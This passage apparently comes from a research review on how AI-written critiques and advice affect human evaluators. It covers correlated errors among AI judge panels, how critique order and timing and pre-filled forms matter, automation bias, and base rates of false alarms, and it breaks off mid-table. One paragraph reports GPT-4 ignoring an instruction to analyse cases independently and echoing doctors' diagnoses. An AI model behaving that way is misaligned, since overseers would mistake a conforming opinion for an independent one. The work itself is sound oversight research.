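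In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine AI models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

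Adding more models hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a panel of 32 models on the same kinds of task and found that it was worth only about two votes when each judgment was scored as right or wrong. It was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 votes when scored on how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item. Changing the panel's members worked better than adding more. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones made the errors more varied and slightly raised the panel's accuracy. The strong models that were removed had mostly duplicated one another.

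Models from one family overlap the most. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes, although the panel did outperform every individual member. On forecasting questions the overlap was larger still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The table applies the formula to these figures:

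| Errors correlated as among | Correlation | Three are worth | Eight are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters (middle of the range) | 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| AI judges from different families | 0.34 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| AI judges from one family | 0.53 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| AI forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In every row but the first, most of the achievable value comes from the first three critiques. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, so the problem may also grow as models improve.

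These correlations come from verdicts and forecasts, not critiques. Researchers who measure them for critiques will need to analyse flawed and sound answers separately, because two excellent critics would agree almost all the time just by being right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes this point about repeated judgments by one model. When the paper pooled correct and incorrect responses, some models appeared to have much more correlated judgments than others, but the difference vanished when it analysed the two groups separately.

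The formula also treats critiques as votes, but an evaluator can sometimes check whether a critique is right. Suppose an evaluator cannot check them and treats each one as doubling the odds that the answer is flawed. Starting from even odds, eight independent critiques would raise the probability of a flaw to 99.6%, while eight correlated critiques worth 1.4 independent ones would raise it to only about 72%. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would therefore be almost certain on weak evidence. An evaluator who can check each critique does not need to count them, because one that identifies a real error is enough to show the answer is flawed, even if the other seven repeat a misunderstanding.

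*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much checking could improve accuracy. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 98.4% figure is an argument for long lists, because a list keeps the minority view that a vote discards. But the evaluator still has to recognise the right answer among as many as 14 wrong ones, most of which agree with one another.

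### Whether people discount repeated advice

Readers who understood that the critiques are correlated would give little weight to a fifth one that makes the same point. Psychologists call the failure to discount such repetition correlation neglect. Experiments with AI advice suggest that agreement among advisers influences people, though not simply in proportion to the number of advisers.

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) kept the arguments the same and changed only how many AI agents presented them. Ninety-three people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. A single chatbot presented every argument, while groups of three or five took turns. A participant who cared only about content should have responded the same way regardless of the number of chatbots.

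People who talked to three chatbots that disagreed with them moved towards the chatbots' view by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while those who talked to one moved away by 0.16. Five chatbots did not shift opinions significantly more than one. People did not report finding the arguments more reliable when more chatbots presented them, but more people mentioned pressure to agree (3% with one chatbot, 12% with three and 20% with five). The researchers suggest that five chatbots were so insistent that some people resisted. That explanation is still a guess, because each group had only about 30 people and the effect appeared on only one of the two topics.

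*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closest among recent experiments to testing the effect of the number of critiques. In it, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser gave a verdict with a short explanation and was right in exactly 70% of cases.

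Three advisers helped more than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from about 64% to 68%. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Accuracy was not significantly higher with five advisers than with one on any task. If the advisers had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But they had all learned from the same 500 cases, which limited how much a fourth or fifth could add.

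What mattered more than the number was whether the advisers agreed. The table covers cases from the three-adviser groups in which a person's first answer differed from that of the majority:

| | Switched when the majority was right | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, all three agreed | 90% | 21% |
| Income, one dissented | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending, all three agreed | 54% | 42% |
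| Reoffending, one dissented | 31% | 75% |
| Dating, all three agreed | 59% | 32% |
| Dating, one dissented | 37% | 65% |

Unanimity made people more willing to follow the advisers, whether the advisers were right or wrong. This is mostly a change in response bias, since people's overall accuracy was only six to nine points higher with unanimous advice than when one adviser dissented. Some of the deference was reasonable, because unanimous advice is usually more reliable. Participants' comments suggest they treated unanimity as stronger evidence than it was. One wrote that after repeated disagreement from the AI, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it".

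With five advisers, a single dissenter also made people defer less on two of the tasks. When the advisers split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and their confidence fell.

A list of critiques resembles a unanimous panel because no item on it defends the answer. This evidence suggests that evaluators would accept too many objections when the critiques are wrong, and that adding one note in the answer's defence might prevent this better than removing a few critiques. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test this, and their advisers gave competing predictions about a stranger, which participants could not check against a text.

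### Second opinions on an AI's verdict

A critique of an AI's answer is a kind of second opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?*. Earlier research on advice gave them some reason to expect second opinions to help. It found that people can partly tell good advice from bad, that independent advisers improve decisions, and that disagreement between advisers can stop people from trusting one of them blindly. But it also found that people put too much weight on their own opinions and discount advice that differs greatly from them.

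In all three experiments, people decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model classified every review and was right on 15. The second opinions came from crowdworkers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's classifications.

The first experiment had 428 participants. A control group saw only the AI's verdict. Three other groups also saw a second opinion on every review, from workers who agreed with the AI about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group. All three groups followed the AI less than the control group. They accepted fewer of its wrong verdicts (less over-reliance) but also rejected more of its right ones (more under-reliance). Accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer when the second opinions often contradicted the AI, and they became more confident in their correct decisions when the second opinions usually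 contradicted it.

In terms of signal detection, rejecting a wrong verdict is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. Both rose together, as they do when someone becomes harsher. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, hits rose by about 12 percentage points and false alarms by about 6. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the overall effect on accuracy was

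0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 points

Assuming the same changes in behaviour, second opinions would have helped overall only if the AI had been wrong more than about a third of the time.

The quality of the second opinions made surprisingly little difference. The workers who rarely agreed with the AI were right on about 42% of the reviews, worse than guessing, while those who usually agreed with it were right on about 72%. (These figures are calculated from how often each group agreed with the AI's right and wrong verdicts.) People still moved away from the AI's verdict when the less accurate group contradicted it, including on reviews where the AI was right. They weren't told how reliable the workers were, and readers of AI critiques often aren't told how reliable the critiques are either.

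The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. Some participants read that it came from another crowdworker and others that it came from a second AI model, though all the opinions came from the same crowdworkers. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups with second opinions, and over-reliance fell in three of them. This time, accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group in the group who believed that a second AI usually agreed with the first and in the group who believed that another person usually disagreed with it. In these experiments, showing a second opinion on every case did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

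In the third experiment, 336 people saw either no second opinions or a button that let them request one. Most people with the button never used it. Under-reliance was again higher among people who had the button, whether or not they used it, but over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The results looked better among people who consulted other workers at least once. Lu and colleagues compared them with people in the control group of similar age, education and other characteristics. The 31 who could consult workers who usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 61% in the control group, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could have been due to chance. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.9, compared with about 0.5 in the control group, which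 would be a real gain in telling right verdicts from wrong ones if it held up in a larger sample. The 44 who could consult workers who usually disagreed with the AI accepted fewer wrong verdicts but rejected more right ones, as before.

Requests may work better because people ask when they already have doubts. Participants asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% versus 47% in the first of these groups), but the difference across both groups was not quite statistically significant. People who choose to ask may also be more careful in ways that matching on age and education does not capture. The equivalent for critiques would be to hold back most of the list until an evaluator asks for more, but an evaluator who overlooks a flaw would not know to ask.

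These experiments are weak evidence about careful evaluators. The film reviews were nearly 300 words long and would take most people about a minute to read, but participants spent around five to eight seconds on each. Many must have been combining the verdicts on the screen without reading the review. The second opinions also came without reasons, so participants could not judge them on their merits. Lu and colleagues suggest that explanations might help people work out which side is right.

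### Number against quality

Two lines of psychological research predict opposite effects when weak critiques join strong ones. The first suggests that the number of arguments alone can sway people. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) had students read three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, for a proposal that would or would not affect them personally. The number of arguments mattered more to students with nothing at stake, and the quality mattered more to students who would be affected. In a pilot study, adding three weak arguments to three strong ones increased agreement among students with nothing at stake, but not among those who would be affected.

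The second line of research concerns dilution. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found that people drew weaker conclusions from informative facts about a person when irrelevant facts appeared beside them. One explanation is that people average the evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose an evaluator rates the strength of each critique from 0 to 10 and gives two critiques an 8. Four more critiques rated 2 would raise the total from 16 to 24 but lower the average from 8 to 4. An evaluator who sums the ratings would become harsher, while one who averages them would become more lenient and might overlook the two serious flaws.

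Recent research suggests that AI is more persuasive when it says more, at least in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed others' views on British political issues. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

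This suggests that the volume of claims explains much of the AI's persuasiveness, although the limits also changed its speed and the length of its messages. The coaching results support this less clearly. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned different instructions to AI models, which led the models to make different numbers of factual claims, and compared those numbers with the change in people's attitudes. After accounting for the total number of claims, the study found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones. This result is also consistent with people giving false claims as much weight as true ones. An evaluator who weighed critiques that way would become harsher with every spurious objection.

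Whether more critiques make judgments more accurate or only harsher probably depends on how closely the evaluator reads. Evaluators with little time, knowledge of the subject or interest in the result are likely to treat a long list as a sign of a bad answer. Some students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues reasoned this way even when they had to justify each decision. One accepted a suggestion based on invented research, commenting "extra evidence always nice". The hit rate and false-alarm rate of such evaluators would both rise as the list grew.

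Careful evaluators who can judge each point should be less swayed by the number of critiques. For them, the greater risk is that several weak objections make the whole list seem unreliable, so they give too little weight to the one that matters. The form of the question may also matter. Asking evaluators to accept or reject each critique separately leaves less room for averaging weak and strong critiques together than asking for a single overall grade, though none of these experiments tested this.

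Researchers could find out which effect dominates by adding the same weak critiques to the lists for both flawed and sound answers. If evaluators then flag more of both, they are probably judging by the number of critiques. If they flag fewer of the flawed answers, the weak critiques are weakening the influence of the strong ones.

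## Whether the order and timing of critiques matter

Two evaluators can reach different judgments from the same critiques because of how and when they see them. A designer can separately choose whether the most serious objection comes first or last, whether evaluators read the critiques before or after forming an opinion, and whether they get the critiques as text or as a rating form with the objections already entered.

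### Which critique comes first

The best-known theory of how order affects judgment is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992. In this model, people start with a belief and adjust it after each new piece of evidence, by an amount that depends on their current belief. As Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, negative information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive information raises a strong belief less.

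Suppose B is an evaluator's belief that an answer is sound, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of the model, an objection of strength s changes this belief to

B × (1 − s)

and a supporting point of strength s changes it to

B + (1 − B) × s

(The full model also scales each strength by how sensitive the person is to negative or positive evidence. This version sets both sensitivities to their maximum.)

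A list of only objections gives the same result in any order, because each objection multiplies the belief by one minus the objection's strength. If an evaluator starts at 0.8 and reads objections of strength 0.5 and 0.25, the belief ends at 0.3 whichever comes first. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes the same prediction for auditors, that order should not matter when all the evidence points one way.

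Order matters when a list mixes objections with supporting points. Suppose an evaluator starts at 0.5 and reads one objection and one supporting point, each of strength 0.5. If the objection comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. If the supporting point comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. The later item has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. For an objection of strength o and a supporting point of strength s, the gap between the two results is o × s, whatever the starting belief. Someone who followed the rules of probability would reach the same belief in either order, because each item would multiply the odds by a fixed amount.

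Experiments outside AI have also found that the order of evidence affects people's judgments. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that later evidence had more influence when the evidence was mixed, especially when the items differed more in strength. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports that order effects persisted when people classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, even though they learned the right answer after each attempt. Professional experience may not help either. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that the order of evidence affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones, who responded to the client's preference instead.

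The predictions change if people judge only after reading everything, as an evaluator does when giving one overall grade. When the items are simple, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to form a judgment from the first few and adjust it once for the rest. Early items then count most (a primacy effect), even if all the items support the same conclusion. When the items are complex, people tend to adjust after each one anyway, so the earlier predictions still hold. In long series, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to respond less and less to new items, so early items again count more. They considered a series of up to about a dozen items short, so most lists of critiques would qualify.

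### What sorting by score would do

Saunders and colleagues sorted their critiques by the model's own helpfulness score. If evaluators adjust fully after every objection, sorting doesn't change the final judgment. If they pay less attention as they read, sorting makes their judgment harsher. Suppose an evaluator starts with a belief of 0.8, reads objections of strength 0.6 and 0.2, and gives the second one half its weight. The belief ends at 0.29 with the strong objection first and at 0.45 with the weak one first. Sorting is useful when the top critique is valid, but if the model scores a spurious critique highest, that critique gets the most influential position.

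Sorting could also make evaluators more lenient. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe a "weak evidence effect", in which weak evidence for a conclusion pushes people towards the opposite one. An evaluator might think that if this is the worst the critic can find, the answer must be good. A feeble objection then counts in the answer's favour, so the list mixes evidence for and against it. Suppose the evaluator's belief that the answer is good starts at 0.6, and the list has one objection of strength 0.5 and one feeble objection that acts as support of strength 0.2. The belief ends at 0.44 if the strong objection comes first and at 0.34 if it comes last. A list sorted by score always puts the feeble objections last, which gives the higher belief.

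No published experiment appears to have randomised the order of AI critiques for human evaluators. The existing critique experiments cannot establish whether order matters. When a list is always sorted by score, evaluators might use the top critique more often because it is better or because it comes first.

The closest test is *First Impressions* (2026), in which people saw an AI summary either before or after reading user reviews. Order significantly affected both their attitudes and their intention to buy. In a follow-up analysis, the AI summary influenced ratings more when it came first, whereas the user reviews had about the same influence in either position. The belief-adjustment model doesn't predict that difference because it doesn't account for who supplied the evidence. In a study by Xu and colleagues, people likewise tended to favour the first of two AI suggestions. Both results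 suggest that people give extra weight to AI output they see first, but the studies used summaries and suggested answers rather than critiques.

### Before or after the evaluator's own judgment

An evaluator can see the critiques together with the answer, or rate the answer first and revise the rating after reading the critiques. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both arrangements on 19 veterinary radiologists who received AI advice. Each radiologist looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it.

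Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who judged first. To isolate the effect of the flag, the researchers looked at findings close to the 60% threshold:

| AI confidence | Reported by those who saw the AI first | Reported by those who judged first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |
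| Difference | 28 points | 15 points |

Radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560, or about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. Most of their 15-point difference therefore probably came from the X-rays themselves, which leaves roughly 13 points to be explained by the flag.

Seeing the AI's output first made little difference to accuracy. Radiologists who saw it first were right on 91% of findings, compared with 90% for those who judged first and 94% for the AI alone. The error rates of the two groups of radiologists imply a d′ (sensitivity) of about 2.4 and 2.3 respectively. Seeing the AI's flags first mainly affected less important findings. When a flagged finding was not critical to the animal's health, radiologists who saw the flag first reported it 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. For critical flagged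 findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. If evaluators behave similarly, early critiques will sway them more on minor flaws than on serious ones.

The radiologists who judged first may have been too quick to dismiss the AI. They often spent little time on its output, and they called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. When they reported a finding the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image in total.

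Judging first had a much larger benefit in a newer experiment. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios. For each, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. Two groups also saw recommendations that GPT-4 had drafted and the researcher had revised, half of them deliberately misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice was that the student was not engaged.

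Trainees who judged first copied the misleading advice completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for those who saw it first. The table sets their accuracy beside that of the radiologists, using only the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to agree most:

| | AI wrong, seen first | AI wrong, judged first | AI right, seen first | AI right, judged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
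| Radiologists | 62% | 66% | 96% | 94% |
| Trainee teachers | 37.3% | 53.5% | 66.2% | 65.2% |

In both experiments, judging first seemed to improve accuracy when the AI was wrong and to reduce it by a smaller amount when the AI was right. If g is the gain and l the loss, judging first raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than l / (g + l) of cases. For the radiologists, this threshold is 2 / (4 + 2), or about a third, and their AI was wrong on only 6% of all findings. For the trainees, it is 1 / (16.2 + 1), or about 6%, and the advice they received was wrong half the time. The thresholds are rough, because the radiologists' differences are within the margin of error and Yan's results do not rule out a larger loss when the advice is right. But they help explain why judging first looked so much better in the trainees' experiment than in the radiologists'.

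The same reasoning applies to critiques. If a critic objects to every answer, judging an answer before reading the critique is likely to help most when many answers are sound. When most answers are flawed and the critic is usually right, an evaluator who sticks to a first impression will miss more flaws.

### When the first judgment gives way

An evaluator can also judge correctly and then change their mind after seeing the AI's opinion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A simulated AI gave assessments that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

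In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. This gap shows how much the assessment misled people, but not that judging first protected anyone, because the share of the first group who were right fell to 43.2% once they had seen the assessment and could confirm or change their judgment. Only 25 of the 150 people in the two groups accepted the wrong assessment outright. Many others apparently compromised on "medium", which was also wrong.

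Seeing the AI's assessments first helped people when the AI was right. In the two other cases, 63.2% of people who had seen them judged both defendants correctly, compared with 35.1% who had not.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had already seen its assessment rated the probability of guilt at 28.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 18.1 for people who had not. The false accusation seems to have added about ten points, even though the AI's assessment was no longer on the screen and the evidence was easy to read. A spurious critique might also lower a grade slightly, even when the evaluator does not accept it.

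A trial with doctors found no clear advantage to consulting an AI before or after judging a case themselves. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 US doctors work through up to six difficult cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and criticised both. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85% on average, and those who consulted it after writing their own answers scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its opinion. The difference between the groups could have been due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who consulted it from the start did significantly better, by 8.9 points. GPT-4 scored 87% on these cases by itself, so it made relatively few errors that judging first could have protected doctors from.

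This trial also revealed a problem with showing the evaluator's judgment to the AI. Doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it apparently did not. In 48% of a sample of 29 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own. When the AI had not seen a doctor's answers, this happened in only 3% of comparable cases. A critic that sees an evaluator's provisional rating may likewise produce objections that fit it, which the evaluator will then mistake for an independent opinion. To avoid this, a developer can have the model write its critiques without access to the rating and show them to the evaluator later.

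### Whether more time helps

Evaluators who see the critiques from the start could in principle correct for their influence, if they have time to think. Rastogi and colleagues express anchoring on an AI's verdict as an exponent. When the two possible conclusions start out equally likely, a simplified version of their formula is

odds = (strength of the evidence) × (strength of the AI's verdict)^β

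When β, the exponent on the AI's odds, is 1, the evaluator gives the AI's verdict its proper weight. A larger β means anchoring. Suppose the text itself favours "sound" by 4 to 1, while the AI's objection favours "flawed" by 3 to 1. With a β of 1, the odds that the answer is sound are 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, so the evaluator passes it. With a β of 2, they are 4 × (1/3)², or 4 to 9, so the evaluator calls it flawed.

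To test whether time reduces anchoring, the researchers asked 47 crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a course. The crowdworkers saw an AI's prediction from the start and believed it was 85% accurate. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. People disagreed with these predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

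In a larger experiment with 479 people, extra time helped much less. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who had 25 seconds for such cases were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people with 25 seconds also learned that the AI's confidence was low. But people who had 25 seconds and no AI prediction were right 61.8% of the time, so most of the harm from seeing the AI's wrong predictions remained.

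### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

The mammography experiment mentioned earlier shows how strongly an early suggestion can affect specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked the radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms to a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with the supposed AI's suggestion in view. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines the results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher:

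| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Some wrong suggestions put the mammogram in too high a category. Like spurious critiques, these reported a problem that was absent or less serious than claimed. The researchers measured how far these suggestions pulled the radiologists' ratings, and the average was 4.0 for the least experienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the most experienced.

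Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading, so the drop in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm if right suggestions also raised accuracy. They did not vary the timing of the suggestions, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether judging first would have helped. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and the AI was simulated.

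*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does compare nine readers' assessments of brain scans with and without AI findings. Of the scans on which the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI findings but only 23.3% with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the pattern is the same as in mammography.

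Seeing AI output early can also make people search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the typical reader's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. If an incomplete list of critiques has the same effect, having evaluators judge the answer before seeing the list would at least ensure that they search the answer once without it.

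### Text to read or a form to correct

Critiques can arrive as text, which the evaluator must turn into a judgment, or as entries in a form, which stand unless the evaluator changes them. McAleese and colleagues used a pre-filled form for CriticGPT's comments but did not compare it with plain text. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind for suggested labels.

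They took 200 quotes from community conversations in New York, mostly about health and vaccination, and 200 from conversations in Boston about problems in marginalised communities. Annotators chose which themes from a fixed list applied to each quote, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five annotators labelled each quote in every condition, and 410 people took part in all. For the New York quotes there were four conditions:

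- no suggestions
- GPT-4's suggested labels as text below the quote
- the same text, with a note that it came from AI
- the suggested labels already highlighted on the form

The Boston quotes served as a partial check, with only the first two conditions. The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested labels for the New York quotes the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions:

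| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| Four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Showing suggestions mattered far more than how they appeared. A note that the labels came from AI did not prevent the shift. Pre-highlighted labels had the clearest additional effect on unanimity, with all five annotators agreeing with GPT-4 on 38% of its labels, the top of the range. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident but were not faster. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 78 with text suggestions and 66 with highlighted labels, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

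More agreement with GPT-4 does not prove that the labels became worse. The themes were open to interpretation, and annotators working alone often disagreed, so the suggestions may have helped some of them understand the categories. But the suggestions changed the conclusions a researcher would draw. Without suggestions, the majority applied the label for people who based vaccine decisions on data to four quotes, compared with 19 when annotators saw text suggestions from GPT-4.

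The shift is a particular problem when developers use the labels to score models. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the annotators' majority labels using F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A list of critiques with a precision of 50% and a recall of 75% has an F1 of 0.6. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its text suggestions. For Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen its suggestions. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the scores rose because people's labels were closer to the models' after seeing suggestions. The models also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either did with unaided people, so using labels influenced by one model would probably raise the other's score too.

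The same circularity could affect critiques. If evaluators list an answer's flaws with a critic's help, and a developer then measures the critic's recall against that list, the critic will look better than it is. Planted flaws, which Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues both used, avoid this problem because the list of flaws exists before the critic sees the answer. For naturally occurring flaws, a developer would need separate judgments from people who had not seen the critiques.

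Forms that need only a click to confirm may make the problem worse in everyday use. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend and lets officials confirm or modify its assessment. They cite figures showing that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much of the agreement comes from the form. We also cannot tell from a confirmed entry whether the person checked it. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the form started every estimate of a finding's likelihood at 0%, and about three quarters of the estimates stayed there. Most findings were absent, but the researchers could not tell whether people had considered those zeros or just left the default unchanged.

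## What false alarms and repeated exposure do to attention

A professional evaluator may read critiques from the same model for weeks, and will learn roughly how often its objections are right. That rate depends on how many of the answers are flawed as well as on the critic. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. If 200 out of 1,000 answers are flawed, it flags 160 of them and 160 of the 800 sound answers, so half its flags are right. If only 50 are flawed, it flags 40 of them and 190 of the 950 sound answers, so about 17% of its flags are right.

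In general, if b is the share of answers that are flawed (the base rate), H the critic's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, the share of its flags that are right is

bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

The table uses the same critic throughout:

| Answers that are flawed | Flags that are right | Unflagged answers that are sound | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.25 |
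| 20% | 50% | 94% | 1 |
| 5% | 17% | 98.7% | 4.75 |
| 1% | 4% | 99.7% | 24.75 |

The critic is equally good at telling flawed answers from sound ones in every row, but it seems to get worse as fewer answers are flawed. If an evaluator takes two minutes to check each flag, finding one real flaw takes four minutes when 20% of answers are flawed and 11.5 minutes when 5% are. For half its flags to be right when 5% of answers are flawed, the critic would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 4%. The flags in the first two rows would meet the earlier example's 33% threshold for showing a critique, but those in the last two would not.

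### Responding to warnings and to silence

Most research on how people react to false alarms comes from aviation, industry and driving. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that false alarms are common in these fields because designers want to miss as few dangerous events as possible, so they set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation from normal. Operators then lose trust in the alarms and respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

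Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to a warning system in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance means acting when the system warns, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "over-reliance". In principle, compliance should depend on how often warnings are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. For the critic in the table, evaluators should comply less and rely more as answers improve.

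Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people separate the two responses this neatly. They had 32 students keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key if the gauge left a safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided and the others had an automated voice alert:

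- One alert was always right.
- One caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms.
- One gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The last two were each right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. The table shows how well each group detected failures:

| Alert | d′ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
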